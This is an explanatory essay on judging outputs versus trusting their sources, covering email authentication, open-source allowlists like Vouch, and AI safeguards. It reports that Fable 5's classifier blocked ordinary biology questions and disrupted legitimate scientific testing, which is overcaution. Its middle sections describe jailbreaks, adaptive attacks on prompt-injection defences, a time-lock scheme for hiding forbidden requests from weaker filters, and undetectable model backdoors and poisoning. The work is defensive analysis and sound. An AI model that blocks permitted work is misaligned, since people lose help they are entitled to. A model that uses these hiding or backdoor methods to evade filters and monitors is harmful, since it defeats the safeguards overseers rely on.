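# Trusting sources instead of inspecting outputs in AI safety

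## Judging an output and judging its source

Anyone who receives work from a stranger can examine the work or ask where it came from. This choice comes up daily in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. Suppose the maintainer of a small library (the person who decides which changes go in) receives a forty-line change from an account with no history. The explanation is fluent, the sender says the change fixes a crash, and the automated tests pass. The maintainer can read the code and work out what each line does, or can find out whether anyone on the project knows the sender, whether the sender has contributed elsewhere, and whether a person or a program is behind the account. Reading the code was the obvious choice when a plausible change took some effort to write. Language models have removed nearly all of that effort, but the maintainer still has to do any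 reading.

An AI company faces the same choice when a user asks its model to explain a piece of malware. So does a website when an automated agent asks for a page, and a software registry when someone uploads a package.

Content inspection means deciding whether to accept something by examining the thing itself. The examiner can be a person reading the forty lines, a classifier scoring an email for spam, or an AI model reviewing another model's answer.

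The simplest way to judge a source is to check it against an allowlist, a list of sources that get through. The gatekeeper refuses anything not on the list or checks it more closely. For example, a maintainer might keep a file of trusted accounts and close everything else unread. But a gatekeeper can know only a few sources personally, so most schemes rely on credentials. A credential is evidence that somebody has vouched for a person, organisation, agent or machine. The issuer grants credentials and can withdraw them, and the relying party accepts a credential and acts on it. If a long-standing contributor vouches for a stranger and the maintainer merges the stranger's change because of that, the contributor is, in a small way, the issuer and the maintainer is the relying party. One organisation can play both roles, as when an AI company checks a customer's identity and then opens its own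 model to that customer.

Provenance is the record of where something came from and how people or machines made it. For example, a software package's description may name the source code it was built from. Anyone can write such a description, so those relying on these claims prefer an attestation, which is a signed statement about how a builder produced something or what a machine is running now.

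Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. A code-hosting site can correctly authenticate a stranger at login, but the maintainer still has to decide whether that person's account should be able to alter the library. Authorisation can also happen without authentication, as when a cinema admits anyone with a ticket without learning their name.

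### What a digital signature proves

Credentials and attestations are only useful if strangers cannot forge them, and the usual protection is a digital signature. The signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, called keys. The private key stays secret. The public key goes wherever verifiers can find it, and working back from it to the private key would take an impractical amount of computing. Signing and checking then go like this:

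1. The signer runs the message through a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, a one-character change gives an unrelated one, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to find two files that share a hash.
2. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and sends the message and the signature together.
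3. The verifier hashes the message that arrived.
4. The verifier uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

RSA, a widely used scheme, does this by raising numbers to powers and keeping the remainder after division by a number *n*. Take toy values: *n* is 33, the private key is the exponent 7 and the public key is the exponent 3. A message with hash 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33, which is 16. The verifier computes 16³ mod 33 and gets 4 back, so the signature fits. If someone had altered the message on the way and its hash were now 5, the 4 would no longer match, and a forger who lacked the 7 could not compute a signature that did. (With *n* this small the forger would find the 7 in a minute. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require keys of at least 1,024 bits, a number of about 300 digits, for signed mail to personal Gmail accounts.)

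A valid signature proves that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove that the signer wrote them, or even read them. A thief who has copied the key can produce signatures identical to the owner's. The verifier also needs a separate reason to believe that the public key belongs to the bank or build server named as its owner, since the mathematics only connects the public key to the private one. And someone can sign malicious code as easily as good code. In *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, the standard for signing email, Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011) likewise claim only that verification establishes that the hashed content has not changed since signing.

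### Two ways of being wrong

An inspector's false positive is a harmless item that it flags, and its false negative is a harmful item that it passes. A gate judges sources instead, so its false positive is a legitimate source that it rejects, and its false negative is a source that it admits and that later sends something harmful.

Misjudging a source has longer-lasting effects than misjudging an output. A maintainer who mistakes one good change for a malicious one loses that change, and the contributor can argue, but turning away a good contributor loses every change that person would have sent, probably without the maintainer ever finding out. Similarly, an inspector who misses one bad change can still catch the next, while a bad source that has been approved stays trusted until someone withdraws the approval. Even if a maintainer identifies everyone correctly, harmful changes can still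 get in, because honest and well-known people make mistakes.

If a change must pass both a check on its source and an inspection of its content, fewer harmful changes get in, but more good ones are kept out. If a credential excuses its holder from inspection, the maintainer saves reading time but risks accepting a harmful change from a credentialed contributor.

### The email precedent

Email providers have judged messages by both content and source for about two decades. Spam filters inspect the wording, links and attachments. But the mail system let any machine put any domain name (the part of an address after the @) in the sender's identity. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, calls this a major obstacle to reducing spam. Three standards now let a receiving server check the domain. All use the DNS, the internet's public directory,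 where domain owners publish records that anyone can look up.

With SPF, a domain's owner publishes an allowlist of the servers that may send mail in the domain's name, and the receiver checks whether the connecting server is on it. The check usually covers the return address that mail servers exchange before the message itself, and readers seldom see that address. Kitterman points out that a fraudster can therefore pass SPF with their own domain and still write a bank's name in the visible "From" line.

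With DKIM, the sending server hashes some or all of a message's content, digitally signs the hash and adds a header that names the signing domain. The receiver fetches the public key from that domain's DNS records, so no outside authority has to certify the key. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the "From" line, so a valid DKIM signature can belong to a newsletter service, a mailing list or a fraudster.

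DMARC ties SPF and DKIM to the domain that the reader sees in the "From" line. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches that one, either exactly or at the level of the organisation that controls both. The domain's owner also publishes a preference for whether receivers should do nothing about messages that fail, quarantine them or reject them, but receivers may ignore it. DMARC reached the formal standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that maintains these protocols, only in May 2026, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026).

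For example, a fraudster might send a message with billing@bank.example in its "From" line from mailer.example, a domain the fraudster owns and has set up properly. SPF and DKIM both pass for mailer.example, but DMARC fails because neither result matches bank.example. If the fraudster then registers bank-billing.example and sends the same text from an address there, the message passes all three checks.

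*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) specifies a defence against forgery of an exact domain and leaves lookalike domains, deceptive display names and all analysis of content out of scope. A pass means that the domain's owner authorised the use of the name. Herr and Levine write that it does not guarantee "that delivery to the recipient's inbox would be safe or desirable". The receiver's decision to deliver the message is a second authorisation, by a different party, and is easily confused with the first. Kitterman describes both kinds of error for SPF. Spammers pass by using disposable domains, and trusted senders pass while a virus is spreading from their machines. Legitimate mail fails when it is forwarded through a server that is not on the domain's list.

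Google made these checks mandatory for mail sent to personal Gmail accounts. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced the rules, which took effect in February 2024. Every sender needed SPF or DKIM. Anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day needed both, plus a DMARC record and a "From" domain that matched the SPF or DKIM domain. These bulk senders also had to offer one-click unsubscription from marketing mail and keep the share of their messages that recipients reported as spam below 0.3 per cent. Their DMARC record could still state a policy of "none", which asks receivers to do nothing about forgeries. Google enforced the rules in stages, and its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* dates a tougher phase, with temporary and permanent rejections, to November 2025.

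According to Kumaran, a milder rule from 2022 had already cut the unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received by 75 per cent. In October 2024, tech360.tv reported Google's results for the new rules: 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, and 50 per cent more bulk senders following good security practice.

These numbers count unauthenticated mail, which is close to a measure of compliance. A spammer who publishes the right DNS records drops out of the count but can go on sending spam. Gmail's filters were blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, so 265 billion is less than eighteen days' worth of blocked mail. A better measure of harm is the number of scams users report, which, according to Wen (2024) in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, was 35 per cent lower in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier.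 But Wen credits all of that year's new security features, including a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam that by itself blocked 20 per cent more spam, so we can't tell how much sender authentication contributed.

Adoption also remains patchy outside bulk senders. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports that two in five of the domains studied had no DMARC policy, and that over a third of those with one used it only for monitoring. Fewer than about 40 per cent of the domains therefore had a policy requesting that receivers act against forgeries.

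So mail providers still inspect the messages themselves. Google does not accept allowlist requests from email providers and will not promise that their messages pass its spam filters. It treats a DMARC failure as one of several factors in deciding where a message goes. This is sensible because a domain check only confirms which domain a message comes from, and the owner of a genuine domain may be a spammer, a careless company or the victim of a break-in.

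Authentication gives the receiver a name to which it can attach a track record. Kitterman expects the reputation of domains to be more accurate than that of numerical server addresses, because domains tend to stay stable for longer. The 0.3 per cent threshold also relies on a domain's track record. Recipients judge individual messages, and their complaints count against the sending domain, so inspecting past messages helps the receiver judge the sender. Without authentication, a forger could run up complaints against somebody else's domain.

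Email authentication is lenient, since anyone can register a domain and publish the records. Crocker and colleagues wanted to preserve the ability of anyone to write to anyone else "without introduction". Experience with email is therefore decent evidence that reliable names help an inspector, but much weaker evidence for schemes in which outputs are inspected only if their source has already been introduced.

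The maintainer with forty lines from a stranger could judge the code or judge its source, and people who run software projects, AI services and websites disagree about which is better. Some would keep inspecting outputs, with better tools and AI reviewers, because any harm is in the code. Some would trust verified people, such as contributors whom a colleague has vouched for or customers whose identity an AI company has checked. Others would trust identified agents, since the sender may well be a program and a program can sign its requests. Another option is to trust attested pipelines, by asking for signed evidence of how a build system produced a package or a model, whoever wrote the code. And some would keep entry open and accept more junk, so that newcomers unknown to any credential issuer can still get their changes read.

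## The case for inspecting outputs, and its limits

The main argument for content inspection is a good one. Reading code directly examines what it does, which judging its source can only suggest. A line that copies a user's passwords to a distant server does the same damage whether a stranger or a ten-year veteran of the project wrote it, and a harmless line stays harmless even if a spammer sent it.

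Inspection also means that a newcomer's good fix can pass on its merits, even if the newcomer has no sponsor, no track record and no identity document that a checking service would accept. Nobody has to decide who deserves a credential or oversee whoever issues it.

Inspecting outputs can reveal when a trusted source is no longer trustworthy, perhaps because a thief has taken over the account or the holder has changed sides. In a recent example, inspection quickly caught compromised packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries that developers already trusted.

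Finally, reviewers get better AI too. If a model can read a change with as little compute as another model used to write it, much of the imbalance between writing and reading disappears. How much disappears depends on how automated inspectors work and how often they are wrong.

### How automated inspectors work

The simplest inspector is a classifier that scores each item and flags those whose score reaches a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so operators often decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, set the threshold to match, and measure how many harmful items get through.

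One well-documented classifier guards Claude, the AI company Anthropic's family of models, against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The main concern is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but block help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Language models then generate examples of allowed and blocked conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, lists flexibility among the method's advantages, because developers can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new training data.

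According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with two stages. As Claude writes an answer, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies these activations by learned weights and converts their sum into a probability of harm. It averages over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe adds very little computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model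 would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a separate language model that reads the answer together with the question. It reads both because some answers look harmless without the question. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second model at 0.45.

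For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent, or one query in 2,000. Anthropic says the system adds about 1 per cent to the computation. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. They found no universal jailbreak, which would have worked on all eight.

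These results are good but less conclusive than they look. Testers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in the earlier system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect three or four in 198,000 attempts, and there would be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The new design also accounts for less of the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent than it seems to, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073 per cent for their own implementation of the earlier system. Expert attackers from outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The miss rate in everyday use is even harder to establish, because there is no flag to count when the system misses a harmful exchange.

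An AI code reviewer works more like a human reader. The project's software sends a language model the proposed change, usually with the surrounding files and the project's rules, and prompts it to look for defects. The model returns comments on particular lines, often with a severity for each, and the project decides which severities block the change. Some set-ups also let the model run tests to check a suspected defect before reporting it. The model can detect that a forty-line crash fix also switches off a security check, which a search for suspicious words would probably miss. But it can also report bugs that don't exist or give a different answer on a second run. Giving the model more context improves the review but also raises its cost, because the project pays for every token the model reads.

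Software registries receive far more packages than people could read, so their scanners combine several quick automated tests. A scanner typically unpacks the upload, compares its files with the hashes of known malware and looks for warning signs, such as deliberately scrambled code or a name one letter away from that of a popular package. It may also compare the new version with the previous one, because a calendar library that starts opening network connections is suspicious. Some scanners also install the package on an isolated machine and record which files it opens and which servers it contacts. The registry combines the findings into a score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to publish the package, block it or pass it to a person.

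Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious uploads are rare. Suppose one upload in 1,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 uploads, it catches 95 malicious ones, misses 5 and flags 999 harmless ones. Somebody has to check all 1,094 alarms, more than nine in ten of which are false.

### Attackers who adapt

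An inspector's error rate describes its performance only on the items tested, and attackers can try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material a model reads for someone else). They adapted automated and human attacks to each defence, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition. The original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, and none proved robust.

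This doesn't show that every inspector is useless. Some of the 12 defences retrain the model or reword its instructions instead of inspecting anything. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all, not how much computing it took to break. But the result is a good reason to distrust any success rate measured on known attacks. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only one technique, and attackers now have good reason to switch to others.

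The effort needed to break a safeguard does matter in practice, though. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found some way past the safeguards of every system it examined. But its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, puts the increase at roughly 40-fold. A safeguard that takes experts a few hours to break will not stop a state weapons programme, but it probably stops many less capable people. Meanwhile, inspecting what AI agents do is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), written for the same institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving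 agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A better inspector might have stopped many of these attacks. Other failures are harder to fix. Harmful content may be indistinguishable from harmless content. The purpose that makes a request harmful may not be in the content. Or the difference may be obvious to anyone who looks, but looking takes too much work. Better AI reviewers help most by reducing that work. They help only sometimes with indistinguishable content, and hardly ever when the purpose is missing.

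### Content that looks the same

The mathematics is clearest for detecting AI-written text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit that applies to every possible detector.

The first is the total variation distance, or TV, between AI text and human text. For any set of texts, the probability that an AI's text falls in the set may differ from the probability that a human's does. TV is the largest such difference across all sets. It is 0 if the AI produces each text with the same probability as humans do, and 1 if the AI and humans never produce the same text.

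The other is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human text, counting ties as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV:

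TPR ≤ min(FPR + TV, 1)

The best conceivable curve starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The area under that shape gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than a coin toss. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. If a teacher wants to avoid false accusations and accepts a false positive rate of only 1 per cent, a detector can catch at most 21 per cent of AI texts when TV is 0.2, and 11 per cent when it is 0.1.

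Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept this bound but dispute the pessimistic conclusion. Suppose the detector has *n* independent texts and knows that they all come from the same source. What matters then is the TV between whole collections of *n* texts, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows unless the two sources are exactly alike. For a single-text distance of TV and a target AUROC of *ε*, the number of texts required grows in proportion to

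(1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − *ε*))

The formula leaves out a constant. If we set it to 1 for illustration, reaching an AUROC of 0.9 takes about 58 texts when TV is 0.2 and about 230 when TV is 0.1. Halving TV quadruples the number of texts needed. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that longer texts also help.

Both results are correct, but they apply to different situations. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a social media account with many posts, where a platform can collect as many samples as it likes. A teacher with one essay or a maintainer with one change from a new account has only one sample. Pooling samples also requires knowing that they come from the same source, so the method depends on account names that other people can't use. Similarly, spam complaints could only count against a domain once email had authentication. And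 if somebody writes half of an account's posts and generates the rest, the formula's assumption that all the samples come from a single source is false.

In experiments, detectors do well on text straight from a model and much worse on text that someone has reworked. Sadasivan and colleagues tested watermarking, in which a developer tilts a model's word choices towards a pattern that a detector can recognise. They used passages of about 300 tokens and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Detection fell from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent after AI software paraphrased the passages repeatedly. A detector trained by OpenAI dropped from 100 to 60 per cent. The models that wrote these passages were tiny by current standards, and the paper offers some evidence that the statistical distance between human and AI text (total variation, or TV) shrinks as models improve. A verdict on one short text is therefore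 weak evidence today, but an intact watermark or a long history of posts can still be strong evidence.

A maintainer may not care whether a machine wrote a change, as long as the change is safe. But the bound holds for any two sources of text, including honest and malicious contributors. Malicious code has to do something malicious when it runs, which usually leaves a difference to find, but cryptography can make even that difference infeasible to find.

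### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter weaker than the model it guards must fail for some models. Operators want a filter that runs faster than the model. They could use an equally powerful filter in place of the model, and they would also need some reason to trust that filter.

The argument relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. In the standard version, the setter multiplies two secret primes to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for the result of squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* at each step. With *n* = 33 = 3 × 11 from the earlier RSA example, *r* = 5 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25 and 31. The setter knows the primes, so they can compute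 (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and get the answer directly from 5⁴ mod 33 = 31. (Here the solver would soon notice that the numbers repeat, but for a large *n* the cycle is far too long for that.) Cryptographers assume that nobody without the primes can skip ahead, even with many computers working in parallel.

The proof then constructs a prompt and a model to go with it:

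1. An attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. Text generators use random numbers to choose their words. The attacker runs a harmless generator but supplies these bits as its random numbers, so the resulting prompt looks just like the generator's usual output.
3. The model works backwards from the prompt to the bits, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
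4. A filter that can't spend that much time can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The obvious objection is that nobody would build such a model. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that people considered a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. The warning is fair, but the theorem shows only that some models defeat every weaker filter, not that any model in use does.

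The paper also has a result about filtering answers, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. The proof constructs both a model and a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. That assumption is reasonable if harm only becomes apparent when someone acts on an answer, as with a complicated business plan. The result is much less relevant to answers that an expert could recognise as dangerous on reading them.

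Neither theorem rules out inspectors that use a model's internals. Anthropic's probe is one of these, and it takes little extra compute because it reuses computation the model has already done. If a model decoded a hidden request in order to answer it, its activations would presumably reflect the decoded request, so a probe would have a chance of catching it.

### Why a model's weights resist inspection

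However, access to a model's internals isn't enough to show whether it is safe. A programmer with the source code of a small library can trace what each line does, but a language model's weights are billions of numbers, and hardly any of them means anything by itself. Testers can run the model, but only on the inputs they think of.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm secretly keeps a backdoor key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

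One such backdoor uses digital signatures. The firm adds a component that changes the model's decision when the input contains a valid signature. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but finding one on which the altered and original models disagree would be as hard as forging a signature. This hides the backdoor only from someone who can query the model but can't look inside it.

In another construction, the firm uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even with all the weights and training data, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a method called random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, for networks with one hidden layer. Both are far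 simpler than a language model, and they left open whether the same trick works for other popular training methods.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who doesn't control the training has less power. If the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, the model must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers for the backdoor to work. A defender with equally many labelled examples can then run the same training and learn the same rule, unless the rule is too hard to learn, in which case the attacker couldn't have installed it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and no set-up produced a backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender needs representative examples of triggers, which may be very hard to get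 without already knowing about the backdoor.

So whoever runs the training is the biggest worry, since they can also use the random numbers or write to the weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues consider remedies against such a party. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding noise to the inputs can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. The customer could also check the model's provenance by demanding proof that the firm trained it correctly, with random numbers that the firm couldn't choose.

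### Purposes that are not in the content

A dual-use request serves a defender and an attacker equally well, so even a clear one may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If researchers and poisoners send the same words, the total variation distance between their requests is 0, and no classifier that reads only those requests can beat an AUROC of 0.5.

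The operator can only decide where to put the threshold. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it announced that it had rewritten the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. The improvement came from recognising harmless questions, such as those about lab results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, whoever sends them. Anthropic gives no figure for the harmful requests that the narrower classifier misses, so we can't tell whether the change made the model less safe.

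Blocking this broadly interferes with legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards disrupted independent tests of Fable 5, and that its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. The safeguards would also have blocked a working scientist with similar questions.

### When looking costs too much

Sometimes a careful reader could easily spot the problem in an output, but nobody has time to read it. Automation has greatly reduced the effort of a first check. Cunningham and colleagues found that having a mid-sized model check every exchange took 50 per cent more computing than the earlier classifiers. When a probe screened everything and the larger model checked only what the probe escalated, the system needed just 3.5 per cent of the computing the earlier classifiers used. An AI company can spread that expense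 over millions of paying users.

Handling the alarms can also take human work. When Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags a question, the user gets a worse answer or tries again, and no employee has to look into it. But a software maintainer who wrongly rejects a report of a security hole leaves every user of the software exposed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have received large numbers of AI-written bug reports, and a convincing false report can take minutes to generate and hours to disprove. An AI reviewer can prioritize the reports, but it will sometimes be wrong, so the maintainer still has to read enough of the code to know when to overrule it.

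## The case for vouched contributors in open source

Most outside changes to open-source software arrive as pull requests. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, a contributor copies a project's repository (its files and their history), edits the copy and asks the maintainers to merge the edits. Anyone with an account can do this, and for years most projects managed without asking who the contributor was. Contributors had to understand the code to write a plausible change, and people who made that effort usually cared about the project. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls this effort "a natural gating mechanism".

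GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, from February 2026, says, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." AI coding tools have reduced the effort of writing a change, but a reviewer still has to work out what problem it is meant to solve, whether it does, whether it fits the rest of the code and who will maintain it in five years.

Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week for reviews, and each review takes half an hour. If ten changes arrive each week and eight are good, the maintainer can merge all eight. Now suppose AI tools raise the number of changes to 40 a week, and 16 are good. The maintainer can still review only ten, and if the good ones look no different at first glance, about four of those ten will be good. The number of good changes merged falls by half even though twice as many arrive. The maintainer needs a quick way to choose which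 ten to review, such as checking whether they know the sender.

It is hard to say how common the problem is. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. It found 1,786, with the monthly count rising from a handful before mid-2025 to 342 in May 2026. But these came from 76 repositories, and two of those accounted for 42 per cent. Many projects close such requests without labelling them, so the true number is higher. The problem seems to be concentrated in well-known projects, which fits a Linux Foundation survey, covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

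Another version of the argument applies even when the code is good. Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, point out that a maintainer who understands a problem can now direct a coding agent to fix it, often with less work than evaluating someone else's fix. An outsider's code is then less useful to the project, whether a person or an AI wrote it, though the outsider's knowledge of the problem is still valuable. Lamb (2026), who maintains the database query engine Apache DataFusion, reaches a similar conclusion in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*. Some DataFusion contributors sent more than ten pull requests in a day and answered review comments within minutes with what looked like unedited AI text. Lamb used to put newcomers first but now plans to concentrate on people who use the software.

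Not every maintainer feels this way. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in 80 per cent of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library. Over the past year these pull requests have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right, and users who would once have only complained about a bug can now send a fix.

### What happened at curl

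GitHub cites curl as an example of the imbalance, but curl's situation has changed a lot since then. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security holes. According to his post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se), the programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019 and paid out more than $100,000. Chiang (2026) notes in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that more than 15 per cent of reports were real in earlier years, but fewer than 5 per cent were from 2025 onwards. Stenberg hoped that people would stop making up reports if there was no money in it.

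The junk did stop by spring, when Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was "not a problem anymore", although nearly every report now showed signs of AI use. daily.dev's summary of that post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the confirmed share back at 15 to 16 per cent. We can't attribute all of this to the end of the bounty, because curl also moved its reports to GitHub and then back to HackerOne, a platform for handling them, within the same few weeks. Stenberg thinks the main reason is that the tools got better, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, and the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js reported the same improvement.

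However, good reports take more work than bad ones, because someone has to fix the problems they reveal. In May, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. In July, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support, so that its maintainers could rest. From 26 October, it asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity problems in public, where more people could help assess them. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts around it describe the main maintainers as overloaded, with no let-up expected for months.

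In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* calls the reports high in quality but says they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as its bug bounty had produced in almost seven years.

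Curl is no longer good evidence that AI-assisted submissions are mostly junk, but it is now stronger evidence that review time is scarce. It is also weak evidence for vouching, because most of its security reports come from people who have never sent it anything before, and Stenberg says a reporter's identity doesn't matter. Accepting reports only from known reporters would have reduced the workload by excluding reports of real vulnerabilities. Rejecting a pull request is less dangerous because a maintainer who knows about the problem can still fix it.

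### How Vouch works

Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp and creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch in February 2026. He wrote in the announcement that AI had eliminated "the natural barrier to entry" that let projects trust strangers by default. Vouch replaces that default with an allowlist.

The list is a text file, usually called VOUCHED.td, in the project's repository. Each line holds one account name, such as "github:maya". A minus sign in front means the project has denounced the account, and a reason can follow the name. Anyone can read the file, and almost any program can process it.

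By default, people with an administrator, maintainer, write or triage role on the repository can vouch for others, according to the project's documentation as ecosyste.ms (2026) recorded it in February. (Triage lets someone sort issues and pull requests without changing the code.) Vouched contributors can't vouch for anyone else, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. A later update, which mitchellh announced the same month, lets a project keep a separate file naming the people who may vouch.

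Suppose Maya, a newcomer, wants to fix a crash in a project that uses Vouch:

1. Maya opens an issue, a public thread for reporting problems, introduces herself and describes the fix she has in mind.
2. A maintainer reads it and replies "vouch". A script on GitHub checks the maintainer's role, adds Maya's name to the file and saves the new version.
3. Maya opens her pull request. This triggers another script, which finds her name on the list and leaves the request open. If she had skipped the introduction, the script could have closed the request before anyone read it, and she would have had to reopen it after getting a vouch.
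4. The project's automated tests run. A maintainer reads the code and asks for a correction, which Maya makes.
5. Someone with write access merges the change. Maya can send her next one without another introduction.

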